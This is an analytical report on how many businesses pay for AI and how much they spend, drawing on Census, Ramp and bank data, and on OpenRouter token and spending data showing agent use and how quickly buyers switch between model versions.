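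The rest of the gap is between firms in the same industry. About 14 percent of retailers told the Census Bureau in the spring that they used AI, while 44 percent of retailers on Ramp were paying for it. Retailers that manage their expenses through a company like Ramp are probably not typical.

The alternative explanation is that the Census Bureau undercounts firms that use AI. Ramp has argued this since 2025, and the Bureau's own interviews showed that Ramp was right about the old question. The St. Louis Fed's economists suspect that the new question still misses a good deal of AI use. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them. In Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is about five times the share that use it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, the production figure for early 2025 would imply that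 34 percent of firms used AI for any purpose, and the figure for October 2025 would imply about 45 percent.

The 45 percent estimate assumes that American firms divide their AI use between production and office work as European firms do. If the estimate were right, there would be little gap left to explain. In late 2025 the Census Bureau also began asking about AI use in 15 business functions. Bonney and colleagues' *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that, by this measure, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one function, about the same share as in the regular survey at the time.

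Bank records offer a better test because they don't depend on the wording of survey questions. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) examined the accounts of small firms that bank with Chase and found that 17.7 percent had paid for an AI service at least once by December 2025. Ramp's rate for payments in that month alone was 46.6 percent. Part of the difference is that the bank's sample includes self-employed people without staff, who buy less AI. Even among small employers, though, only 26.1 percent had ever paid.

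| | Ramp: paid in March 2026 | Census Bureau: used in the two weeks to May 3, 2026 | JPMorganChase: ever paid by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms covered | 50.4% | 19.8% | 17.7% |
| Technology or information | 77% | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| Finance | 68% | 33.9% | |
| Retail | 44% | about 14% | |
| Construction | 35% | | 8.9% |

The gap is therefore probably due mainly to which firms choose Ramp. The Census question may still miss some users, since more small employers had ever paid for AI than said they had used it recently, though some of those who had paid had presumably stopped using it. JPMorganChase notes that its 17.7 percent is close to the Census rate at the time, but some of that agreement is coincidence. The bank counted any past payment and included people without employees, while the Census Bureau counted recent use, including free use, and excluded those people.

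Adoption rates also depend on how surveys weight firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. If each firm counts in proportion to its workforce, the 18 percent that Bonney and colleagues found becomes 32 percent. An executive survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which also weights by employment, put adoption at 78 percent in November 2025. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's household survey, which Allen also cites, 41 percent of workers said that month that they used generative AI at work. The Census rate is the most suitable of these for estimating how many small firms use AI, because it counts a firm of three people as one firm, but it doesn't show how many of those firms pay for it.

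### What small firms' bank accounts show

JPMorganChase's sample is much larger than Ramp's, and its firms are more ordinary. It covers 4.6 million small firms in 15 industries that had Chase business deposit accounts at some point between 2019 and 2025. It excludes firms with more than three accounts or locations, and firms with too few transactions to count as active. The researchers searched for payments to the providers of more than 500 AI tools, including chatbots and older products such as marketing software.

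Here, an adopter is a firm that has ever paid for an AI service, and a user is a firm that paid during the period in question. A restaurant that subscribed to ChatGPT for one month in 2023 and then cancelled was a user in 2023 and is still an adopter today. Because the adopter rate includes firms that no longer pay, it is a poor guide to AI providers' current revenue.

In the study, firms founded in 2025 took six months to reach 10 percent adoption, while firms founded in 2019 took 77 months. JPMorganChase describes this as almost 13 times faster. The contrast is less impressive when you compare the dates when each group reached 10 percent. The last column below counts from January of the founding year, so the date would be some months later for firms that opened later in the year.

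| Year founded | Months to reach 10% | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77 | June 2025 |
| 2020 | 62 | March 2025 |
| 2021 | 51 | April 2025 |
| 2022 | 37 | February 2025 |
| 2023 | 23 | December 2024 |
| 2024 | 15 | April 2025 |
| 2025 | 6 | July 2025 |

The share of firms paying for AI reached 10 percent at nearly the same time among old and new firms. Firms founded in 2019 took over six years to get there mainly because ChatGPT didn't exist for the first three or four of those years. Newer firms are more likely to pay for AI from the start, with 6.5 percent of those founded in 2025 already paying when they began operating, compared with 1.2 percent of those founded in 2019. But one would also expect this difference if cheap AI tools became available to everyone at once.

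Having employees makes a larger difference to AI adoption than having more revenue. Among firms with revenue under $250,000, 27.6 percent of employers had adopted AI by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 percent of firms without employees. Even the larger firms without employees reached only 19 percent. The researchers suggest that someone who runs a business alone has less time to learn new tools. Some may also use a personal subscription, which a business account wouldn't show.

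The median small firm that paid for AI spent about $30 a month in total in 2025, and a quarter spent more than $90. The median had been about $80 in 2022. It fell because so many new customers arrived with a single cheap subscription, even as existing customers spent more. Firms that began paying in 2019 went from about $50 a month to about $90 by 2025, and those that began in 2024 went from $20 to $29 a year later. By 2025, 63 percent of paying firms spent no more than $40 a month, up from 38 percent in 2019.

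Small firms have also become steadier customers. The study counts a firm as a consistent user if it paid in at least half the months observed or was among the top tenth of spenders that year. Consistent users made up about 55 percent of users in 2022 and 2023, when many firms were trying chatbots for the first time, and about 64 percent in 2025.

Among buyers of generative AI, the share that made at least twelve payments in a year rose from 4 percent to 30 percent. This probably understates how many keep their subscriptions, because a firm that subscribes to one service in March can make only ten monthly payments by December. But a firm with two subscriptions reaches twelve payments in six months, and 28 percent of paying firms bought more than one AI service in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2019.

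### Who spends the money

Ramp now emphasizes spending per employee more than adoption. Its *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* gave a median of $12 per employee a month among firms that pay for AI, and $7,401 among the top 1 percent. The $7,401 is the median within that top group, so half of those firms spend more.

| AI spending per employee per month | Summer 2026 report | September 2026 | October 2026 |
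|---|---|---|---|
| Median paying firm | $12 | $15.70 | $16.32 |
| Top 10% of paying firms | $650 | $813 | $801 |
| Top 1% of paying firms | $7,401 | $9,568 | $10,200 |

Ramp's *2026 summer spending benchmarks* (2026) describes heavy adopters as pulling away from the rest. The gap did widen in dollars between the summer report and October, when the top group's spending figure rose by about $2,800 and the median by about $4. In percentage terms, both rose by a little over a third, while spending by the firms in between grew more slowly.

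Among firms that pay for AI, small ones spend a median of $23 per employee a month and large ones spend $3. At those rates, a firm of ten people would spend $230 a month and a firm of 200 would spend $600. The large firm is more likely to pay for AI, but it may have bought it for only one department. Venture-backed firms spend a median of $76 per employee, compared with $7 at firms owned by private equity.

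With a distribution this skewed, the adoption rate has little to do with total spending. Imagine 100 paying firms with ten employees each, and suppose they spend the amounts in Ramp's October figures:

| Firms | Monthly spending per firm | Total | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $102,000 | $102,000 | 54% |
| 9 | $8,010 | $72,090 | 38% |
| 90 | $163 | $14,688 | 8% |

If another 100 firms started paying and each spent the median amount, the number of payers would double but total spending would rise by only 9 percent. A 16 percent cut in the biggest spender's bill would cancel out that increase.

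Real spending is more concentrated than in this example. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic receive, and that these businesses are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Many of these companies probably depend on the same investors, so their budgets could shrink at the same time.

Monthly AI spending by firms on Ramp quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026, while the share of firms paying for AI rose by about 40 percent in the year to March. Most of the increase in spending must therefore have come from firms spending more, not from new customers. Growth has slowed a lot since then, and total AI spending rose only 1.65 percent in October.

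Since June, Ramp has tracked subscriptions, coding agents, and tokens and APIs as separate categories. In its newer breakdown by department, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian thinks customer service may rely on cheaper models than coding does, in which case customer service teams would have to use them far more to generate the same revenue.

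### What executives say they spend

The Atlanta Fed's executive survey gives much larger numbers. In March 2026, senior executives reported that their firms had spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase of about half (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*).

These averages are a poor guide to what small firms spend on access to models. The survey covers firms of all sizes, and its averages give more weight to firms with more employees. The spending question also covers hardware, worker training and IT staff support, as well as software and subscriptions. A company that spends $50,000 on training and $5,000 on subscriptions would report $55,000.

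Spending is skewed here too. More than half of the executives expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. To limit the effect of extreme answers, the researchers replaced those above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile. Without this step, the average for 2026 would have been $3,108, so adjusting the answers of about one firm in a hundred changed the average by a third.

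Ramp's October median works out to about $196 per employee a year, close to the executives' $200. The match is partly coincidence, because Ramp leaves out firms that pay nothing and doesn't count training or staff. But in both sources, the typical firm spends little and a few firms spend a great deal.

Barrero and colleagues multiply their average by the number of private-sector employees to get about $280 billion of AI spending in 2026. This total includes everything firms expect to spend in connection with AI, including the wages of their own IT staff. Much of it will never reach a company that sells AI models, so the figure is easy to misuse in debates about whether AI companies can pay for their data centers.

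### Spending that none of these sources see well

Neither set of payment records includes free tools, but this doesn't distort an estimate of revenue, since nobody paid for them. The Census Bureau counts free use, though in late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of its respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI.

Some of what looks like consumer spending is business use. When an employee uses her own $20 ChatGPT subscription at work, the payment doesn't appear in her firm's card or bank records, and her manager may not know about it. OpenAI still receives the $20 and counts her as a subscriber. An estimate that adds consumer and business spending together should not adjust the business figure for these subscriptions, because the consumer figure already includes them.

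AI that comes inside other software is the hardest to count. Google includes Gemini in its Workspace office programs, and Ramp says it probably undercounts the firms that use Gemini there. Ramp's figures also depend on how it detects payments. When it improved its detection of payments for Google's API in late 2025, the share of firms it recorded as paying Google for AI rose from between 1 and 2 percent to about 4 percent.

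JPMorganChase doesn't count AI features in other products. Some software companies bill for these features separately, most often per seat. In Ramp's summer report, products that bill by use accounted for 36 percent of spending on such features, up from 24 percent a year earlier.

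## Who buys on a pay-as-you-go marketplace, and for what?

Card and bank records rarely show what buyers use AI for, but an aggregator's logs can show roughly what kind of work each model does. The best-known logs come from OpenRouter, which opened in 2023. In August 2026, when OpenRouter agreed to join the payments company Stripe, it said more than 10 million developers and companies used its marketplace, which offered over 400 models and processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day (OpenRouter, 2026).

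A developer opens one OpenRouter account and sends every request through the same API. OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that runs the chosen model, and charges the posted price per token plus a small fee. The developer can try a competing company's model by changing the model's name in her program, without a new account or contract.

Economists use OpenRouter's data because they can match each model's weekly token use to its prices. Pay-as-you-go buyers don't get negotiated discounts, so multiplying a model's tokens by its posted prices gives a fair estimate of what buyers spent on it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) made this calculation for 358 model versions from 41 developers in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They rebuilt most of the history from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings.

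| Period | Tokens per week |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | 12 billion |
| Week to November 24, 2025 | 7.18 trillion |
| Early August 2026 | 74 trillion |
| September 2026 | 124 trillion |
| October 2026 | 164 trillion |
| Week to November 22, 2026 | 210 trillion |

The first and fifth figures come from Zhang and colleagues, the two November figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the August and September figures from Selland's *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (2026). Volume has doubled about every ten weeks since early 2024 and shows little sign of slowing.

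OpenRouter publishes separate figures for only the 50 most-used models and combines the rest, about 6 percent of tokens, in a single row. Selland at first thought that several expensive models had lost all their customers, but they had only dropped out of the top 50.

### What buyers did with 100 trillion tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Three of the study's five authors worked at OpenRouter and two at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). OpenRouter benefits when people treat its rankings as a guide to the whole industry, so the study's claim that its data are "a representative cross-section" of use needs outside support. The token counts are less open to doubt.

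The researchers studied records of billions of requests. The records included the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the model had called a tool, but not the prompts or answers. The researchers assigned each account to a country by its billing address and found that more than half of usage came from outside the United States.

To find out what the requests were about, the researchers used labels that OpenRouter had produced by running about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses through a Google text classifier. The classifier read up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and returned a category, such as role-playing games, with a confidence score. The researchers discarded labels that scored below 0.5 and grouped the rest into broader uses. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that the sample covered only customers who had agreed to share this information in return for a discount.

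Programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late November. The starting figure is less certain because OpenRouter did not label requests consistently until May 2025. Anthropic received more than 60 percent of the spending on programming for most of the period.

Open-weight models, which accounted for about a third of all tokens by the end of the study, had a different mix of uses. Around 52 percent of their tokens went to role-play, in which a user and a model act out a story or a game, and programming came second. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players prefer open-weight models because the models often have weaker content filters. Among Chinese open-weight models, role-play accounted for 33 percent of tokens, and programming and technology together for 39 percent.

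The classifier put nearly 60 percent of role-play tokens under role-playing games and about 15 percent each under writers' resources and adult content. The two published versions of the study differ on whether adult content is part of role-play or a separate use, so the role-play total is approximate.

These proportions differ greatly from those on ChatGPT's consumer plans, where programming made up about 4 percent of conversations. Part of the difference arises because the OpenRouter figures count tokens rather than conversations. Programming requests on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general ones, so half of the tokens would correspond to a fifth or a quarter of the requests. That is still several times ChatGPT's share, as one would expect from a service that sells to developers.

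The classifier may also have overcounted programming. It read only the first thousand characters of a request, or about 250 tokens. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens of input, so it read about 1 percent of a typical one. An agent's prompt often opens with standing instructions from the tool's maker. If someone used a coding agent to draft a sales report, the classifier could easily have labelled the work as programming.

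The mix seems to have changed little since then. In Zhang and colleagues' data to October 2026, programming accounts for half of classified tokens and technology for a fifth. The other ten uses, including translation and trivia, make up the remaining 30 percent.

### The shift to agents

In October 2026, API keys that OpenRouter labels as agentic accounted for 76 percent of the marketplace's 790 trillion tokens, up from 8 percent a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). An API key is a code that a program sends with each request to identify the account to charge.

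OpenRouter labels every API key each month as agentic, human or mixed. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) lists some of the signals it uses: how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have, and how quickly one request follows another. Timing is useful because a person has to read an answer before typing the next question, while an agent can continue at once. 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenRouter weights seven signals and adds them up to a score.

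A monthly label for a whole key is crude, though. If a developer chats with a model and runs an agent on the same key, all her tokens get one label, and a little more work by the agent could move all of them from mixed to agentic the following month. This may explain some of the jump from 8 to 76 percent. Programming already made up more than half of tokens in November 2025, a month after agentic keys were at 8 percent, so a lot of coding must have gone through keys that OpenRouter labelled human or mixed.

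Human use of the marketplace has kept growing. Agentic keys overtook human ones on February 6, 2026. Between then and August 10, token use by agentic keys grew 14-fold, while use by human keys grew 2.8-fold. In October, human and mixed keys together used about 190 trillion tokens, roughly six times the whole marketplace's monthly total in late 2025.

Agents also resend the same text far more than people do. In September 2026, cached text made up just under 90 percent of the tokens on agentic keys. Output and reasoning made up only about 1 percent, compared with around 12 percent on human keys. At the end of the month, agentic keys were using about seven times as many tokens as human keys. These figures imply that human keys were still producing about 1.7 times as much output. That ratio is imprecise because the 1 percent is rounded, but counting only output would remove most or all of the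 agents' lead.

The cached share of agentic tokens had been closer to 60 percent in January. The increase probably comes partly from longer jobs with more rereading and partly from sellers getting better at recognizing text they have already processed.

### Who leads in tokens, and who leads in dollars

Chinese models have led OpenRouter's token rankings since about the start of May 2026. In the week to November 22, six of the top nine models were Chinese. They processed 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models. Only one Chinese model was in the top nine a year earlier, according to Yicai Global.

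Measured by spending, the leading developers on OpenRouter are American. Anthropic took in the most money for most of 2026, until Google passed it at the end of November. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) dates this to November 30, while 中财网's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026) says Sunday, which was the 29th. On the day it took the lead, Google received 51.5 percent of spending on the two companies' models.

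Google's three-point lead in spending was for a single day and could soon reverse, but its share had risen by more than 10 points in a week, after the release of its Gemini 4 Neon model that month. OpenRouter's head of insights attributed the change mainly to Gemini's performance on complex coding tasks, and less to its price. No Google model was among the ten largest by tokens over the 30 days to December 7, so that list alone would not have shown Google's new lead in spending.

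In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to December 7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed the most tokens, 77.8 trillion, while Claude Opus 5.5 processed 9.82 trillion. Claude would still have brought in more money if its average token cost more than eight times as much.

Anthropic lists Claude at $20 per million output tokens, which implies $4 per million for new input and, at the usual discount, 40 cents for cached input. If 90 percent of the tokens are cached input, 9 percent are new input and 1 percent are output, the average price is about 90 cents per million. The DeepSeek figure in the table is an assumed average of 5 cents per million.

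| Model | Tokens in the week | Assumed price per million | Spending | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 77.8 trillion | $0.05 | $3.9 million | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.82 trillion | $0.90 | $8.8 million | 11% | 69% |

DeepSeek would need an average price of about 11 cents to match Claude's revenue. Anthropic gives larger discounts on cached text for some of its newest models. The largest would lower Claude's average price to 65 cents and its revenue to $6.4 million, which is still well above DeepSeek's.

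Zhang and colleagues estimate that in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but 83 percent of its paid revenue. In a typical week, the ten largest model versions bring in 88 percent of revenue.

Token rankings also include free models. A free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra processed 4.56 trillion tokens in the week to December 7, almost half as many as Claude Opus 5.5, but brought in no revenue. Aubakirova and colleagues left the developer xAI out of one programming chart because it had given its models away for a time.

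Selland collected daily data from early August to mid-September 2026 and found that about 80 percent of tokens went to models priced under $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3 percent to models priced at $5 or more. That small share still represents a good deal of money because, at input prices, 3.3 percent of tokens at $5 cost as much as 55 percent of tokens at 30 cents.

If the same models are sorted by output price instead, only 57 percent of tokens went to models charging under $1 per million output tokens, and 10.5 percent went to models charging above $5. Neither measure gives the share of spending, because each puts all of a model's input and output tokens in one price band.

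A model can also change bands when its seller changes the price. On August 18, one developer cut a model's price from $5 to $2.50, and four days later to $2. The cuts moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of the top band. If that model is counted at its old price, the top band's volume grew by 2 percent. Selland had first attributed the drop to customers abandoning expensive models.

Buyers' total spending has grown much more slowly than their token use. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November 2026. Using tokens to estimate revenue would have overstated this market's growth almost sixfold.

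### How typical are these buyers?

OpenRouter's data leave out subscriptions, direct purchases from model developers, purchases through large cloud companies, and open-weight models that firms run on their own computers. Large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly absent too. Zhang and colleagues think the remaining buyers are mainly application developers who want to be able to switch models, and that these buyers are the most sensitive to price and quality.

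Cheap open-weight models probably look more popular on OpenRouter than they are elsewhere, because an aggregator is most useful to firms that buy from several developers. A firm that uses only Claude has little reason to pay OpenRouter a fee when it can open an account with Anthropic, while a firm that divides its work among DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude needs one account instead of three. Consistent with this explanation, Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models account for 19 percent of enterprise tokens, whereas most of OpenRouter's largest models in late 2026 are open-weight.

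Customers include large institutions as well as start-ups and individual developers, according to 中财网. The largest buyers are coding agents that process trillions of tokens a week. OpenRouter's data count each agent as one application, however many people use it, so the data are better evidence of how software makers choose models than of how many individuals or small firms pay for AI.

A few heavy users can also distort the totals. Tool use on OpenRouter jumped in May 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues traced most of the jump to one large account. An application using 2 trillion tokens a week would have dominated the marketplace then, but would have been about 1 percent of the total in late November 2026. A single customer now has less effect on overall volume, though it can still noticeably change the figures for one model.

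Token volume is highly concentrated in a few models. In the week of November 30 to December 6, two DeepSeek models processed about 42 percent of all tokens, according to 鉅亨網's *#openrouter 新聞*. Tencent's Hy4 Flash lost 65 percent of its volume in the week to December 7, a fall of about 16 trillion tokens, which is more than twice what the whole marketplace processed in a week a year earlier. The rankings can't show whether one large customer left or thousands of small ones did.

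### Growth compared with the large developers

Zhang and colleagues tested how representative OpenRouter is by comparing its growth with that of the large AI companies. Its token volume had grown no faster than the total Google reports for all its products. Its paid revenue had grown much faster than the revenue of the largest developers:

| | Approximate growth in revenue per year |
|---|---|
| OpenRouter, paid models | 10- to 30-fold |
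| Anthropic | 4.5-fold |
| OpenAI | 3-fold |

In the more recent figures, spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold from January to mid-November, a pace of about tenfold a year. That is at the low end of OpenRouter's range but still more than twice Anthropic's rate. OpenRouter started from a much smaller base, and part of its growth may come from developers who previously bought elsewhere, so rising spending on the marketplace is weak evidence about the growth of the whole industry's revenue.

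The token comparison is more reassuring, but it may no longer hold. Google's total reached 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, and OpenRouter has grown very fast since then. The tokens processed by Google's APIs grew about 4.6-fold over the year to the third quarter, while OpenRouter's volume grew 29-fold over the year to late November. A difference of a couple of months between the periods can't explain a gap that large.

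Even similar growth would not prove that the buyers are similar. Google's total includes AI search summaries, which could grow as fast as coding agents on OpenRouter without having anything else in common with them.

### What share of the market does OpenRouter have?

OpenRouter handles about 1 percent of the world's inference, according to a commonly repeated estimate. 凤凰网 attributes the estimate to Chris Clark, the company's co-founder and chief operating officer, and gives a volume of 28 trillion tokens a week. That volume was out of date when the article appeared in August, because OpenRouter had already announced more than 10 trillion tokens a day, or more than 70 trillion a week.

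If 28 trillion tokens was 1 percent, the world was processing 2.8 quadrillion a week, nearly four times the total that Google reported for May. This is possible, but no public data can confirm it. By late November, OpenRouter's volume was 7.5 times the level in that estimate. Its share would have stayed at 1 percent only if total inference had grown as fast, and the growth of Google's APIs suggests that total inference grew more slowly. In September, OpenRouter processed around 577 trillion tokens, about two fifths as many as Google's APIs would process in a month at their third-quarter rate. OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens is probably several percent now.

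OpenRouter's share of spending is likely to be lower than its share of tokens because so many of its tokens are cheap. There is no good estimate for the whole industry, since published spending figures are mostly shares and growth rates, not dollar totals. A rough comparison is possible for Anthropic, which reported revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $630 million a week. The $8.8 million a week assumed above for Claude Opus 5.5 would be 1.4 percent of that. Including other Claude models on OpenRouter would raise the percentage, and any growth in Anthropic's revenue since June would lower it. Even with generous assumptions, OpenRouter is unlikely to account for more than a few percent of Anthropic's revenue.

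## How quickly do paying developers switch models?

A leading model on OpenRouter typically loses half its share of spending within about three months, and almost all of it within a year. Zhang and colleagues estimated this from a weekly panel of 451 products over 138 weeks, from February 2024 to October 2026. The estimate leaves out free versions, which earn nothing.

The study tracks individual versions of models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version's trained parameters don't change after its release, so it can do the same work a year later. Its price seldom changes either. Developers of closed models changed a version's list price in fewer than 5 percent of months. A version usually loses share because better alternatives have appeared.

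Zhang and colleagues count a version as "frontier" if its test scores were in the top tenth of versions on sale when it appeared. They followed 62 of these from their fourth week, which gave buyers time to try them. The median version had lost half its share of spending 12 weeks later, three quarters after 20 weeks, and about 96 percent after a year. The half-life across all versions was 13 weeks, so less capable models lasted hardly any longer.

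OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached 18 percent of spending but was below 1 percent a year after launch. Model developers keep selling old versions long after most spending has moved to other models. They typically announce a version's retirement 11 months after release, when it has a fortieth of its peak share, and stop serving it after 16 months.

### Why a version loses share

In the study's model of demand, a version loses share at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the growth of rivals' capability. To estimate that sensitivity, the researchers compared the shares of more and less capable versions, allowing for differences in price, speed and developer. They combined many test results into one capability scale, on which one unit is the standard deviation among models with a price. They estimated the sensitivity at 2.74, so a version one unit more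 capable than another at the same price would have about 15 times its share (e^2.74).

The best available model improved by 1.03 units a year. The average frontier version had 1.6 percent of the market, and it could lose share only to the other 98.4 percent. Its yearly rate of decline is therefore:

2.74 × 1.03 × (1 − 0.016) = 2.78

This is a continuous rate, like compound interest in reverse, so after t years the version keeps e^(−2.78t) of its original share. A version that starts with 5 percent of the market would decline as follows:

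| Time | Part of its share kept | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 5.0% |
| 3 months | 50% | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 25% | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 6% | 0.3% |

If rivals improved half as fast, the version would keep 25 percent of its share after a year instead of 6 percent. As a check, the researchers measured the loss directly, without using the sensitivity or the growth rate, and got a rate of 2.56. The formula's rate was therefore about 8 percent too high.

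How quickly a model loses share depends heavily on what buyers use it for. A coding agent can fail at a whole task because its model makes a mistake, so programmers have a strong reason to switch to a better model. The table shows how long a frontier version took to lose half its share of tokens in each use.

| Use | Measured half-life | Half-life implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks | 12 weeks |
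| Technology | 14 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Science | 15 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Finance | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 29 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Health | 38 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Translation | No decline | 22 weeks |

The formula is about right on average across the study's twelve uses, but it predicts too fast a decline in role-play, health and translation. In these uses, buyers kept adopting a frontier version for much of its first year. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12 percent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 percent in programming. The overall half-life of twelve weeks mostly reflects programmers' behavior, because they account for so much of OpenRouter's traffic. A marketplace with less coding would probably have shown a slower decline.

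### Who gains the share?

Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year. Newer versions from the same developer took 10 to 14 percent of the lost share, and price changes accounted for almost none of it.

The timing of releases can't establish this, because comparable rivals appear more than once every two weeks. A version's share fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a rival's release, but it also fell by about 21 percent in the few four-week periods without one. Zhang and colleagues instead added up the share that each product gained each week. Their baseline was versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, because they assumed that buyers' opinion of these was stable. With most other baselines and definitions of a frontier version, the part taken by rivals was between two thirds and nine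 tenths. It fell to about half when the baseline included only versions at least a year old. When the researchers assumed that buyers see one developer's versions as closer substitutes for one another, the part taken by the developer's own successors rose to about a third.

Studies of individual launches seem to contradict this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as many tokens as the new model gained. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released earlier that month, seemed to add to total use without taking tokens from other popular models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a research workshop, concludes from this work that demand for a new model rarely comes from other developers' users.

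Both findings can be true, because one concerns shares and the other concerns tokens. Suppose a version handles 100 of the 200 tokens in a market. If a rival launches a model that attracts 100 tokens of new work, the version's share falls from a half to a third, even though no customer has left. The launch studies also covered only about 20 days after each release. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual adjustment takes five and a half weeks, because buyers first have to test a new version on their own work.

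### A falling share can mean steady revenue

Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version's revenue was only 8 percent lower than in its fourth week, even though its share of tokens had fallen by 91 percent.

For example, a version with 10 percent of a market worth $1 million a week earns $100,000. If the market grows to $12 million and the version's share falls to 0.8 percent, it earns $96,000. If the market grows only to $4 million, it earns $32,000 at that same share.

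The second case is closer to what a large developer faces, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 3 to 4.5 a year. Zhang and colleagues calculate that at those growth rates, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. The 8 percent figure also leaves out versions that developers withdrew within a year, which had declined faster. With a different definition of a frontier version, the fall was 39 percent even on OpenRouter.

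### How many customers stay?

Within 277 applications that buy through OpenRouter, a frontier version's share fell by about 5 percent a week, compared with 7 percent on the marketplace as a whole. The 5 percent is probably too low, because OpenRouter lists only each application's ten most-used models and a declining version eventually drops off the list. Versions therefore lost share because applications gave more of their work to newer models, not because the applications that used them lost business. A new frontier version typically entered an application's top ten a week after it reached OpenRouter.

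But a coding agent can have thousands of users, and a version's share of the agent's tokens would fall even if only new users chose newer models. Finding out whether existing customers leave requires following the same customers over time. Aubakirova and colleagues did this by grouping users into cohorts by the month they first used a model, then counting how many used it again in each later month.

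Most cohorts shrank quickly. Two of those with the highest retention were the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. About 40 percent of them were still using the model in the fifth month. People who started later were much less likely to stay. Aubakirova and colleagues think the early users had found the first model that could do a particular job, and then built their software around it. Alternatively, people who try a model as soon as it comes out may be more serious developers, who would stay longer with any model that worked.

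No cohort of Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick users stayed at an unusually high rate. Retention in DeepSeek R1's April 2025 cohort rose again around the third month because some users who had left came back. The researchers suggest that these users had tried the alternatives and preferred DeepSeek.

The 40 percent retention rate overstates loyalty, because it counts anyone who used the model at all that month. A developer who moved nearly all her work to a rival but kept one old program running would still count as retained. But a user who stopped using Claude 4 Sonnet may have stayed with Anthropic by moving to a newer Claude model.

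### Using several models at once

Switching is easier for a firm that already uses more than one model. Demirer and colleagues found in Microsoft Azure records that the share of firms using several models in the same month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still had more than 90 percent of their usage on one model, which suggests they were mainly trying out the others.

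Even the 50 percent may overstate how many firms split their work between model developers. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so many firms that used two models probably used two from OpenAI. A firm that replaced one version with another mid-month would also count as using both.

Using several models seems more common elsewhere. Fradkin (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter data, found that many applications there used more than one model at a time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 users of chat assistants and found that they used an average of 2.8 services each, with only 17.6 percent using just one. The respondents were more interested in technology than most people, so the average for all users is probably lower.

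OpenRouter's buyers switch more readily between closed models than from closed models to open-weight ones. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) grouped models into 20 products by developer and tier, and estimated how a change in one product's price affected demand for the others. If a closed product's price rose by 10 percent, use of another closed product would rise by about 1.3 percent, while use of an open-weight one would rise by less than 0.1 percent. The exact ratio is uncertain because individual models' prices barely moved, and much of the price variation came from changes in which models made up each product.

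### Recovering the cost of a model

The leading models change much faster than the leading AI companies. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of tokens, and none had existed that February, according to Demirer and colleagues. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led in tokens at some point in 2025. In spending, though, Anthropic led in 106 of the 116 weeks to May 2026 that Zhang and colleagues examined. It stayed ahead by replacing its own models, and released 8 of the 30 frontier versions that appeared in that time.

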